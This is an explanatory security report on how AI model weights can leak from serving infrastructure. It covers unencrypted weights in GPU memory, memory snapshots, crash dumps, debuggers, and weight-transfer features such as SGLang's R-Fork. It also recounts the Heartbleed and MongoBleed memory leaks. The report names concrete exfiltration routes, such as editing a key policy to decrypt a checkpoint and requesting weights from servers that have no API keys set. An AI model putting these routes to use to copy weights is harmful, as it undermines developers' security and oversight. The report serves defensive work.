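# How Model-Serving Infrastructure Can Leak Model Weights: Memory Snapshots, Side Channels, Container Escapes and Debugging Hooks

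## Where a model server keeps its weights and why it must be able to read them

A trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a plan for combining them, called its architecture. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning at tens of millions of dollars, but copying the resulting weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own machines, or retrain it for other purposes, without the developer's knowledge.

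The serving layer is the software and hardware that loads a model and answers requests with it. It needs the weights in a form it can calculate with, so whoever can read the server's memory may be able to copy them. Several ordinary features and faults of computers give that kind of access. A memory snapshot is a copy of a running program's or machine's memory, saved so that an operator can restore it later. A debugging hook is any interface that lets developers or operators inspect or control a running program. A container escape is a flaw that lets a program act outside the package meant to isolate it. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of computation, such as power use, from which an observer can infer secret data. All four predate large AI models and affect every kind of server. A model server differs mainly in that its memory holds a single, very valuable object, gigabytes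 in size, for as long as the service runs.

Imitating a model by querying its public interface is a different threat. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to a user who can only send queries.

### From storage to the GPU

A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 30 gigabytes (GB). Before the service starts, those weights sit in files called the checkpoint, usually encrypted and usually in a cloud provider's storage service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement in which one key encrypts the files and a second key encrypts the first. The second key stays inside a key management service, a separate system that performs decryption for callers its policy permits. The owner therefore has to guard permission to use the second key, because a caller with that permission can open the checkpoint without knowing the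 key itself.

At start-up, the inference engine, which is the program that runs the model, fetches the weight files. Well-known engines include vLLM, SGLang and Triton. The engine also schedules and groups incoming requests and keeps a cache of intermediate results. It runs on a machine called the host, commonly inside a container, which isolates a program while sharing the host's operating-system kernel (the core software that controls memory and devices). In a cloud, the host is often a virtual machine. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart, since they may belong to different customers, or tenants.

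Encryption in transit protects the files only while they cross the network. Encryption at rest ends when the engine opens them, or sometimes earlier, because many storage services decrypt a file before sending it to a caller with the right permission. Either way, the host's main memory then contains unencrypted weights. The engine can release its copy once the next step is complete, but the operating system may keep recently read files in its own cache.

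That next step takes the weights to the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does nearly all of the arithmetic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) traces their route from host memory, across the PCIe link that joins the processor to the GPU, and into the GPU's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The GPU driver, the software through which the operating system controls the device, arranges the transfer. The data moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 GB per second for a full-width PCIe 5.0 link. At that rate the 30 GB could cross in about half a second, though a real start-up takes longer because storage and networks are slower. A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which are connected by fast links.

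Once the weights are in HBM, they stay there. The GPU reads them on every forward pass, which is one run of the calculation through all the model's layers, but never changes them. Jain and colleagues contrast this with training, when the weights change constantly and are kept on a few closely managed clusters. A finished checkpoint goes out to many machines, often rented ones in other companies' buildings, and stays in their memory through millions of requests. For speed, engines also store the weights in large contiguous blocks, roughly in the order they are used. Jain and colleagues argue that someone with a raw copy of the bytes can use this regularity to work out where the layers begin and what shape they have, even without the engine's own records.

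### Why encryption has to end before the arithmetic

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, every layer multiplies a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, by a table of weights *W*. Each entry of the result is a sum of products:

*yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ*

The circuit that computes this needs the actual values of *W*. Ordinary encryption is designed to destroy every arithmetic relation between a number and its encrypted form, so multiplying by an encrypted weight gives noise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that inference, which means running a finished model, requires "full access" to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Encryption at rest and in transit protects the weights in storage and on the network, but not where the server uses them.

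Could the server keep the weights locked away and fetch each piece only for the moment of use? The speed of the hardware makes this very unattractive. You and colleagues give the memory bandwidth of an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, as 3.35 terabytes per second in its SXM version. The number of times per second that it can read the whole model is therefore

3,350 GB per second ÷ 30 GB ≈ 112.

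A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so this one can generate a single stream of text at no more than about 112 tokens a second on one such GPU, however fast the GPU does arithmetic. The actual speed is somewhat lower because the GPU must also read its cache of the earlier text. An engine can exceed this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass. If the weights had to cross the PCIe link again for each token, the limit would be 63 ÷ 30, or about two tokens a second. Newer GPUs have faster memory, which raises the first limit in proportion, but a model server that must answer at conversational speed still has to keep its weights in GPU memory.

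Engines batch requests, so a GPU can read a block of weights once and apply it to every request in the batch before moving on. With 32 requests in a batch, the cap on total output rises to about 3,570 tokens a second, while each user still gets at most 112. In tests of Llama 2, an openly published model, Chrapek and colleagues found that larger batches gave more throughput because each token required less data movement. Throughput stops growing when the arithmetic, or the cache of earlier text, becomes the bottleneck. A very large batch could make total output tolerable even with weights streamed over PCIe, but each user would still wait half a second per token.

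A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, mention one with 16.4 billion weights, of which about 2.8 billion are active for any token. At 8 bits per weight, the GPU reads about 2.8 GB per token instead of 16.4 GB, which raises the cap for a single stream on an H100 from about 204 tokens a second to nearly 1,200. The saving shrinks with batching, because different users' tokens are routed to different experts and the GPU ends up reading most of them.

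This saving does little to protect the weights, because the router's choice changes from token to token and the server must have all the experts available. Some engines keep idle experts in host memory and load them into HBM when a token needs them, which is considerably slower. The idle experts are then readable in host memory instead of HBM. Either way, a full copy of the server's memory contains all 16.4 billion weights, although each token uses only about a sixth of them.

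This argument proves only that the weights must be unencrypted inside the chip, at the point of multiplication. A GPU could in principle keep the tens of gigabytes in HBM encrypted and decrypt each block on its way to the arithmetic circuits. Jain and colleagues say that current GPUs leave HBM unencrypted because decrypting on every access would be too slow, but future engineering could change that. Encrypting HBM would stop someone from reading the weights with a probe on the memory. It would do little against hostile software already running on the GPU with the engine's permissions, because the hardware would decrypt the weights for that software too.

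### Computing on encrypted weights

Two branches of cryptography are the one real exception to the argument above, because they allow arithmetic on numbers that the machine doing the calculation cannot read.

Homomorphic encryption transforms numbers so that operations on the encrypted forms correspond to operations on the originals. Adding the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 gives an encrypted 5, which only the holder of the key can read. Multi-party computation instead splits each number among several machines. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers and splits a secret *x* into two shares, *x₀* and *x₁*, that add up to *x* modulo a large power of two. Each share on its own looks random. The servers calculate on their shares, exchange messages when a step requires it, and never reconstruct the secret.

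Either method could hide weights from the machines that use them, but most published systems hide the user's queries instead. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) says that homomorphic encryption can be applied to either a language model's weights or the user's queries. The fastest recent systems encrypt the queries. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, state that their server holds the weights in plaintext and that they do not try to protect them. *Cerium* (2025), which spreads the work over several GPUs, makes the same assumption, and in You and colleagues' TurboFHE the weights enter the calculation as plain constants. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they say otherwise.

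The phrase "model privacy" in this literature can mislead in the same way. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that 49 protect both the input and the model, but they define model privacy as hiding the server's weights from the client. A system can meet that definition while its server holds every weight in plain form, which gives no protection against a thief inside the server.

With that in mind, the measured speeds are a lower bound on what encrypted weights would cost:

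| System | Task | Measured time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, processing 128 tokens of input | 366 seconds | one H100 |
| You and colleagues | the same model, 128 encrypted tokens of input | 94.5 seconds | one H100 |
| You and colleagues | the same | 25.3 seconds | eight H100s |

Encrypted inference is getting faster quickly. The two single-GPU results appeared about two months apart, and the later one is nearly four times as fast. But it is still much slower than unencrypted inference. Eight billion weights at 16 bits fill 16 GB, which an H100 reads in about 5 milliseconds. An unencrypted pass would take at least roughly that long, and 94.5 seconds is about 20,000 times longer.

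Those figures cover only reading a prompt. Generating text is harder because each new token depends on the previous one, which the server cannot read. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole generation loop on the server and selected each token under encryption. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with just over a hundred million weights, took 544 seconds on one H100, down from 4,715 seconds before their optimisations.

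Encrypting the weights as well as the query would require still more computation. When only the query is encrypted, most multiplications combine an encrypted number with a plain one, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation. Encrypting the weights and leaving the query plain avoids the extra computation only in the first layer. That layer's output depends on the secret weights and is therefore encrypted, so every later layer must multiply encrypted numbers together. The final output is also encrypted under the weight owner's key, so a person or machine holding that key must decrypt the answers, and the place where the key is kept becomes a target for attackers.

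The best evidence on the other side is *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025). It reduces encrypted matrix multiplication to a few ordinary matrix multiplications, for which programmers have spent decades writing fast code, and gets the slowdown for square matrices down to a factor of 4 to 12. Matrix multiplication is most of what an unencrypted model does, but the gap for a whole model is still large for two reasons. The paper's baseline is double-precision arithmetic, which is much slower than the 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic that model servers use. And under encryption the other steps take the most time, especially the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, which Das and colleagues identify as the dominant cost. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the present slowdown is permanent.

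Multi-party computation suits secret weights better, because the owner can split the weights into shares just as a user splits a query, but it is also slow. *Federated Inference (2026)* measured a slowdown of about 50 to 200 times on a laptop with only one party and no network, so the figure reflects the extra arithmetic alone. Real networks add further delay. Das and colleagues list 164 seconds per token for a three-server system running a model in the 7-billion class, and project 27 minutes per token at 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours at 405 billion. A faster design needs 23 to 38 seconds per pass at 7 to 13 billion weights, counting only the live part of the work, plus 255 to 419 GB of fresh key material for every query. Security in these schemes also depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so running three servers in one data centre under one administrator would give the weights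 very little protection.

Das and colleagues put the overhead across the field at 1,000 to 100,000 times plain inference. Chrapek and colleagues reached a similar judgement a year earlier, with overheads of up to 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption, compared with a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on GPUs with hardware isolation. The largest model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. A commercial service cannot absorb a thousandfold overhead, so for now the exception is only theoretical, and a working model server holds readable weights.

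### Who can read the weights once they are loaded

On an ordinary server, without special isolation hardware, at least the following can reach them.

| Position | What it can reach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the engine's own process | Host memory during loading, HBM afterwards | It has the engine's permissions. Every library and plug-in that the engine loads has them too. |
| Root, the administrator account on the host | Memory of every program and container on the host | Root can attach a debugger, take a snapshot or swap the engine for an altered one. |
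| Operating-system kernel and GPU driver | All host memory, and HBM on the host's GPUs | They allocate memory and arrange the transfers. |
| Hypervisor | Memory of every virtual machine above it | It assigns memory and GPUs to the virtual machines. |
| Devices with DMA, including other GPUs on a shared link | Any memory that the hardware's access rules leave open to them | They read without going through the processor. |
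| People with physical access | The PCIe link and the memory chips | They can insert a probe or remove parts. |

The table describes what each position permits but not how easily an outsider can reach it. Some positions include others. A program that escapes from its container to become root on the host gains everything in the second row, and probably the third, because root can normally load new kernel code. Other positions can be reached independently. A technician with a PCIe probe doesn't need a password, and an attacker can control the engine remotely.

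HBM is harder to tap physically than the host's removable memory modules or the PCIe link because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Most servers also have a unit that limits which memory addresses each device can use through DMA, so DMA is dangerous on systems where this unit is off or configured too loosely.

Many people and companies hold these positions legitimately. System administrators have root because they maintain the machines, and cloud companies run the hypervisor as part of the service they sell. The sources differ on which of them to treat as potential thieves. Jain and colleagues trust the engine, the operating system and the drivers, and worry about neighbouring machines, neighbouring GPUs and physical probes. Chrapek and colleagues include the cloud provider and the cluster's administrators among the attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls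 everything outside a small protected area, whether by breaking in or by being on the staff. A developer that owns its data centres can reasonably drop the cloud company from the list, but it still has administrators to consider. One that rents GPUs from several suppliers has to consider every position in the table.

Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent the machine's owner and the hypervisor from accessing a program's memory. It aims to remove several of these rows, but the first remains under any such scheme because the engine has to use the weights.

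### Reading the weights and stealing the credential

Someone who gains access to a server's memory can steal the weights themselves or the credential (a password, token or key) that the engine uses to fetch the checkpoint from storage and have it decrypted. The engine needs this credential at start-up and often keeps it, or can request another, so that it can reload after a crash.

The clearest difference between the weights and a credential is size. The weights in the running example take up 30 GB, and a thief needs practically all of them, while a credential takes up a few kilobytes at most. Suppose a server has a memory disclosure flaw, a bug that makes a program send out parts of its memory that it should not, and each faulty reply contains 4 kilobytes of memory. With luck, a thief could get the credential in a single reply, but copying the weights would take about 7.5 million replies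 even if no two overlapped.

On most servers the GPU's memory is separate from the host's, and a bug in code that runs on the CPU leaks host memory. After start-up, the weights are mainly in the GPU's memory (HBM), where such a bug can't reach them, but the credentials are in host memory with the engine's other working data. A bug that is of little or no use for copying the weights directly can therefore still leak credentials that let an attacker obtain them.

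Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which the attacker never touches a GPU server. The attacker takes over an administrator's account at Amazon Web Services, finds the encrypted checkpoint in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects it. The account can edit the key's policy, so the attacker adds a line giving themselves permission to decrypt, then decrypts the checkpoint without having to break the encryption. The attacker could have gained access to the account through a deceived employee, an infected laptop, a leaked token or a bribed insider, so credential theft is a wider problem than the serving layer. A model server's memory is one of several places where an attacker could look for a credential.

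An administrator's account is the extreme case. The engine's own credential should permit much less, perhaps only reading one checkpoint from one network. How much an attacker gains from a stolen credential depends on how narrowly its policy is written, which a leaked memory page does not reveal by itself. A stolen credential can also expose more than a direct copy of the weights in HBM would. HBM holds only what the server is running, while a loose policy may give access to earlier and later versions of the model, or to other models under the same key.

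The credential and the weights in memory also need different defences. For the credential, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a key policy that releases the key only to a program whose identity the hardware has verified, and a log of every use of the key. They also suggest that owners of especially risky models might keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Moving the service out of the cloud account would stop the attacker from editing the policy, but it would add a network connection to secure and require software that is difficult to build. None of these measures protects weights that are already unencrypted in HBM, because a program that copies them from there makes no request to the key service and leaves no entry in its log.

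## Snapshots, crash dumps, debuggers and weight-transfer commands: what the documentation shows

Some programs that copy weights out of a server's memory are legitimate tools, which operators use to start servers faster, find bugs and update a model that is still in training. Vendors' documentation is good evidence of what these programs copy and who may run them, because engineers have to be able to follow it. It does not show how often operators leave the copies unprotected.

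### How a GPU snapshot works

Starting an inference engine can take minutes, and its GPUs sit idle in the meantime. Operators can shorten the wait by starting the engine once, saving an image of its memory and launching later copies from that image. Engineers call this checkpoint and restore. They often call the image a checkpoint too, but it is different from the weight files also called checkpoints.

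On Linux the usual tool is CRIU, which saves a running program's memory, threads and open files. GPU memory lies outside a program's normal memory, so CRIU relies on plug-ins for each make of GPU, according to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*. The plug-in for NVIDIA hardware uses a utility called cuda-checkpoint. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the reference for the driver functions involved, and NVIDIA's original account of the utility give this sequence:

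1. The driver locks the engine's process, which blocks new calls to the GPU.
2. The GPU finishes the work it already has.
3. The driver copies the contents of GPU memory into host memory.
4. The driver releases the GPU.
5. CRIU writes the process's host memory, which now includes everything that came from the GPU, to files.

Restoring reverses the sequence, on the same machine or on another with the same type of GPU chip.

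As an alternative to step 3, the driver can map all of the engine's GPU memory onto the GPUs of the program that requested the snapshot, and that program then copies the data to storage of its choice. The calling program must be a separate process, and it identifies the engine by its process number. NVIDIA therefore documents a standard way for one program to obtain all of another's GPU memory. The reference lists no privilege the caller needs, but NVIDIA's own snapshot product runs the tool from a privileged program.

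The engine cannot use its GPU between the lock and the restore, so a thief who used this method would interrupt the service, though perhaps only briefly. At the PCIe speed given earlier, copying 80 GB of GPU memory to host memory would take at least 1.3 seconds, and copying it back would take as long. Users could easily attribute a pause of that length to a busy server.

### What the saved image contains and where it goes

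NVIDIA has built these tools into Dynamo Snapshot, a product for Kubernetes, which many operators use to run containers across a cluster. Dynamo Snapshot takes the snapshot after the engine has loaded the weights and warmed up, but before the engine has joined the cluster or answered a request.

Engines reserve most of the spare GPU memory for their cache of users' text. On a B200, a recent data-centre GPU, a snapshot of a model with only 0.6 billion weights came to about 190 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). Releasing the empty cache before taking the snapshot cut it to about 6 GiB. For gpt-oss-120b, an openly published model, the snapshot was 129 GiB after the same step, and NVIDIA reports that weights make up most of the size of such snapshots. NVIDIA is developing a version that saves the weights separately, which in its tests produced a process image of 6.7 GiB and a weight file of 74 GiB.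 Either way, the snapshot contains the complete model and no customer conversations.

The image goes to a storage volume attached to the cluster. *Snapshot*, NVIDIA's user guide for the product, requires storage that many machines can read and write if workers are to restore on different machines, and the installer assumes such storage by default. A privileged agent on each machine does the copying, so the containers that run the model need no special rights. In automatic mode, the software looks for a matching snapshot when a worker starts and creates one in the background if it finds none. An operator who turns this on may have full copies of several models in storage without having requested any of them individually.

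The volume's access rules protect this second copy. The key policy that guards the original weight files does not apply to it. NVIDIA's guide does not mention encryption. The underlying storage system may well encrypt its disks, but it would still decrypt the image for any machine allowed to mount the volume. The image can also contain the engine's credentials, because it includes host memory.

Serverless platforms offer the same capability as a service. They start a customer's program when requests arrive and stop it afterwards, so slow starts are a constant problem. In July 2025, one such platform, Modal, announced that its snapshots could now include GPU state (Modal, 2025). The feature is still in alpha, and customers have to switch it on.

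Whether a Modal snapshot contains weights depends on the customer's code. Modal's *Memory Snapshots* explains that a snapshot captures whatever the program does in a designated start-up phase, and the guide's main example loads a language model onto the GPU in that phase. Snapshots without GPU memory can also contain weights, since the guide's example of one loads a small model into host memory first. But customers have a reason to leave large weights out, because reading a snapshot from Modal's distributed filesystem is no faster than reading the weight files from it. Modal recommends snapshots mainly for skipping other work, such as compiling code.

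One program can have several snapshots, because a snapshot works only on the type of machine that made it. Modal says a program written for one kind of GPU needs two or three. The platform also takes new snapshots to keep up with its own software and security updates, and redeploying a program makes its old ones obsolete. The guide gives no date by which Modal deletes obsolete snapshots.

Both companies' products work mainly with programs on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models for now. This restriction protects those models less than it might seem to, because much of the difficulty with several GPUs is getting the processes to reconnect and resume. A thief can recover the weights from a stolen image without resuming it, if they can work out how the engine arranged the bytes.

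Hypervisors can also snapshot virtual machines, independently of any AI software. A full snapshot saves the virtual machine's main memory and disk, but usually not GPU memory. When a virtual machine has a whole physical GPU to itself, the hypervisor generally cannot save the GPU's state, and common platforms block memory snapshots while the GPU is attached. Some products that divide one GPU into several virtual ones can suspend or move a running virtual machine, which copies its share of GPU memory. A snapshot of the disk alone can still be the most useful to a thief, because engines often leave the downloaded weight files there.

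### Crash dumps

When a program fails, Linux can write a crash dump (also called a core dump) of its host memory. By default, the dump includes the program's working memory but generally leaves out data mapped from ordinary files and memory on devices such as GPUs. A dump from a model server in normal operation is therefore likely to contain users' requests and credentials but not the weights. In its 2023 signing-key case, Microsoft suspected that a crash dump had exposed the key.

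A host crash dump can still contain weights if the engine crashes while loading them or while asleep. vLLM (2025) describes a sleep mode that frees the GPU for another model. Its first level moves the weights into host memory so that the engine can wake quickly, while its second level discards them. A host dump can grow as large as the memory the program was using, and many administrators limit its size or turn dumps off. This loses little on a model server, since vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) reports that host dumps contain little of use for diagnosing GPU errors.

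NVIDIA provides a separate core dump for GPU errors, which an engineer has to enable. Once enabled, it includes GPU memory unless someone sets the "lightweight" option listed in NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. NVIDIA replaced that option with finer controls in version 12.5 of CUDA, its GPU programming software. The size of a full dump depends on how much GPU memory the engine has reserved, not on the size of the model, so on a B200 it could approach the 190 GiB of the snapshot described above. The file is easy to find because its default name consists of a fixed prefix, the machine's name and the process number.

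vLLM's developers recommend different settings. The combination in vLLM's guide skips the GPU's global memory, where the weights are, because engineers can trace most errors without it and the dump is much faster to write. An engineer who follows this advice gets a file with no weights in it, while one who enables the feature and changes nothing else gets the whole model. The two files have the same default name and come from the same function, so an operator cannot tell from a policy of "GPU dumps enabled" whether weights are reaching the disk.

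Engineers can also request a dump from an engine that has not crashed. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how to do this when an engine stops responding. The engineer sets up a named pipe (a file through which programs pass messages) before starting the engine, and later writes to it to trigger the dump. The example again excludes GPU memory. This function is also off by default, but if an operator enables it, anyone with permission to write to the pipe can trigger a dump. The settings chosen at start-up determine whether that dump contains weights.

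### Debuggers and profilers

A debugger can read a live program's memory without writing a dump. vLLM describes a setting that stops the GPU when an error occurs and keeps its memory intact until an engineer attaches cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's debugger for GPU programs, to inspect it.

A debugger attaches to a process through process tracing, the Linux mechanism that lets one program control another. Root can trace any process on the host. An ordinary user can trace only processes under the same account, and several Linux distributions further restrict this to processes that the tracing program started. A program in a container normally cannot see processes outside that container. So an attacker who can attach a debugger to the engine usually has root access or controls the engine's account already, and in both cases could have reached the weights without a debugger.

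Sharing an account can also expose credentials. vLLM can use Ray, a framework for distributing programs, to run across several machines. According to vLLM's *Security*, the main process then copies nearly all of its environment variables to every worker machine. These variables often hold storage keys and access tokens, and another process under the same account on a worker can read them. Even a storage key intended only for the main process is copied to every worker unless the operator has listed it as an exception.

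Profilers measure performance and reveal much less. GPU performance counters record totals such as the number of memory reads. An observer might infer something about a model's architecture from these totals but could not read its weights directly. NVIDIA's drivers have limited the counters to administrators by default since 2019. vLLM can also start and stop a software profiler over the network, but only if the operator has configured one, and the vLLM project advises against doing so in production.

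### Commands that bring weights into a server

Engines also have commands for moving weights, mostly for reinforcement learning. There, a model generates answers, a separate training program adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were, and the engine needs the new weights before the next round. Whether such a command can leak weights depends on the direction of the transfer.

vLLM transfers weights from the trainer to the engine. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* lists commands to open a channel, start an update, send the weights and finish the update. The only command for querying the engine's weights returns a version label. An outsider who could call these commands might replace or corrupt the model but would not receive a copy of it.

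vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about who can call them. vLLM's security page lists the update command among those that need no API key even when the operator has set one, because the key covers only certain groups of addresses on the server. It does not mention any further condition. The weight-transfer page adds that the commands work over HTTP only in development mode, which is off by default. If that page is right, outsiders can't reach the commands on a normally configured server, but everyone who uses them has to turn on development mode. That mode also opens a command that runs arbitrary methods inside the engine. vLLM calls this command "extremely dangerous" and says never to enable the mode in production. Training clusters, where operators have a reason to enable it, hold a developer's newest weights.

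The transfers themselves also need protection, because vLLM's documentation describes all communication between the machines in a deployment as insecure by default. PyTorch's distributed functions, which vLLM uses for some of this communication, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, which provides a second channel for commands, also has no authentication or encryption. In each case, the project recommends an isolated network. This design is common and reasonable for high-speed computing, but it leaves few barriers to an intruder who is already inside the network.

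SGLang is stricter, at least in its main version. Its reinforcement learning guide classifies the commands that release, reload or update weights as administrative. The server refuses them unless the operator has set a separate administrator key and the caller presents it; the ordinary API key does not work. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* describes the opposite default in a sister project, SGLang-Omni, which leaves its administrative commands open until the operator sets a key, for compatibility with earlier versions.

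### Commands that send weights out

Some newer commands do send weights out of a running server. *Let Tensors Fly* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, introduced R-Fork, which lets a new server copy its weights from a running server instead of from storage, using either of two methods.

In the first, the new server sends an HTTP request to the running one, and the two set up a communication group for each pair of GPUs. The running server then broadcasts its weights through these groups, which slows its answers to users. In LMSYS's instructions, the running server needs no special start-up option to serve as the source.

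The second method uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read a second machine's memory over a network without involving the second machine's processor. At start-up, the source registers the GPU memory that holds its weights with the network card. The new server requests the memory addresses and matching access keys over HTTP, then reads the weights directly from the source's GPUs. The source keeps serving users without interruption. For this method, the operator does have to enable the function on the source in advance.

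R-Fork loads DeepSeek-R1, a model of roughly 600 GB, in seconds rather than minutes. Unlike a memory disclosure flaw, it delivers the model complete and in order by design. Both servers build the same model structure before the transfer, so the recipient has less to work out than someone with a raw memory dump.

LMSYS's article does not mention the source checking who is requesting the weights. In July 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, classed the same kind of remotely triggered broadcast as a vulnerability in SGLang servers with no API keys set. It is unclear from SGLang's current documentation whether setting a key fixes the problem, because the guide's list of administrative commands includes those that bring weights in but not those that send them out. A network that admits only trusted machines would block a stranger either way. RDMA normally works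 only inside a data centre, so an outsider would first need control of a machine there.

vLLM's *RFork Guide* documents a function similar to SGLang's for vLLM on Huawei's Ascend chips, in which a planning service directs each new server to a suitable source. NVIDIA's ModelExpress also copies weights from GPU to GPU when a running server already has them. Training can use RDMA too. In LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), the training side assembles a copy of the new weights in host memory and sends it from there to the engines, which puts one more readable copy in the data centre while the training runs.

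SGLang can also share weights between programs on one machine. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that a model with about a trillion weights took 527 seconds to start, including 495 seconds to load from disk. To avoid that delay, a separate background program, the Weight Cache Daemon, keeps the weights in GPU memory when the engine stops. A new engine connects through a Unix socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) and receives handles that map the weights into its own address space. This takes 0.63 seconds and copies nothing, since both programs use the same physical memory.

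The daemon is off by default. Before an engine uses the weights, it compares its settings with the daemon's, including the model, the number format and the type of GPU. This check prevents errors but doesn't verify who is connecting, so access depends on which programs can open the socket. LMSYS lists security hardening as future work. The daemon also changes how an operator has to respond to a break-in, because stopping a compromised engine no longer removes the weights from the GPU.

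The table gives the position for each function that can copy or expose weights.

| Function | What it copies | Who may call it | Where the copy goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU checkpoint and restore | All GPU and host memory of the engine | In NVIDIA's product, a privileged agent on each machine | Host memory, then shared storage |
| Serverless GPU snapshot | Whatever the customer's code has loaded by then | The platform, once the customer has opted in | The platform's distributed filesystem |
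| Virtual-machine snapshot | Disk and main memory; GPU memory only with some virtual GPUs | Administrators of the hypervisor or cloud account | The provider's storage |
| Host core dump | Working memory of the program, normally without GPU memory | The operating system, after a crash | A file or crash-collection service that the administrator chooses |
| GPU core dump | GPU memory, unless the settings exclude it | Whoever sets the engine's start-up options; for dumps on request, anyone who can write to the pipe | A file named after the machine and process by default |
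| cuda-gdb | Any memory the engineer chooses to read | Root, or the engine's own account where Linux allows it | The debugging session |
| vLLM sleep mode, first level | All weights | The operator; over HTTP, any caller who can reach a server in development mode | Host memory |
| SGLang R-Fork | All weights | Other servers; in the flaw CERT/CC reported, anyone who could reach a server without API keys | GPU memory of another server |
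| SGLang Weight Cache Daemon | Nothing, but it gives access to all weights on the GPU | Local programs that can open its socket | The weights stay in place |

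## Incidents in which the contents of memory leaked

Four well-documented leaks from ordinary servers, none involving an AI model, give some idea of how the contents of memory reach outsiders. Two came from flaws that made servers send out pieces of their memory. In the third, a company left a whole memory dump open on the web. The fourth is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which many people still attribute to a crash dump, although Microsoft has withdrawn much of that explanation.

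### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that many servers use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat function lets a client check that a connection is still open. The client sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. From March 2012, OpenSSL failed to check the stated length. A client could send a few bytes, state a length of 65,535 bytes, and receive up to about 64 KB of whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory. The client needed no password and could repeat the request any number of times.

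Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. OpenSSL's developers disclosed it on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that the flaw affected 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, including at least 44 of the top 100.

The leaked memory often contained fragments of recent traffic, such as passwords and session cookies. It was less clear whether an attacker could get the server's private key and use it to impersonate the site. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) argued that this was extremely hard and probably impossible on most servers running NGINX, the software Cloudflare's own web server is based on. NGINX loads its key at a low memory address at start-up and puts incoming messages at higher addresses, and the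 flaw reads only upwards from the message. Cloudflare's engineers had searched gigabytes of leaked memory without finding a key.

Cloudflare then put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try to steal its private key. About nine hours later, two people had the key. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, had sent 2.5 million requests over the day, and Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre had sent about 100,000. Cloudflare put a correction at the top of its article and advised everyone to replace their keys.

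The key was easy to recognise because an RSA private key (RSA is a common encryption method) depends on two large prime numbers, and a computer can test whether a number is prime. Cloudflare explained in a later article that most of the successful entrants had tested every block of 1,024 bits in the leaked memory. Finding one prime is enough, because the public key contains the product of the two, and dividing that product by one prime gives the other.

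Cloudflare's argument about addresses covered the key as NGINX loads it, but OpenSSL makes more copies of the primes while it works. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys* traces the complete primes in the leaks to a long-lived copy that OpenSSL keeps for fast arithmetic. The article's own attack used a damaged copy, in which the memory allocator had overwritten the first 16 bytes.

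Heartbleed could leak private keys, but nobody knows how many it leaked. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at four sites and found no attempts to exploit the flaw before its disclosure. Afterwards they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within 24 hours. But four sites are a very small sample, and the flaw had been live for two years, so they could have missed earlier attacks.

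### MongoBleed

In December 2025 a flaw of the same class appeared in MongoDB, a widely used database program. A client that sends MongoDB a compressed message also states the message's uncompressed size. Akamai's *CVE-2025-14847* explains that the server reserved that much memory without checking the size. If the client overstated it, the unused part of the reserved memory still held data from earlier operations, which could include passwords, access keys and customers' data. The server could return some of this data in an error message, even to a client that had not logged in.

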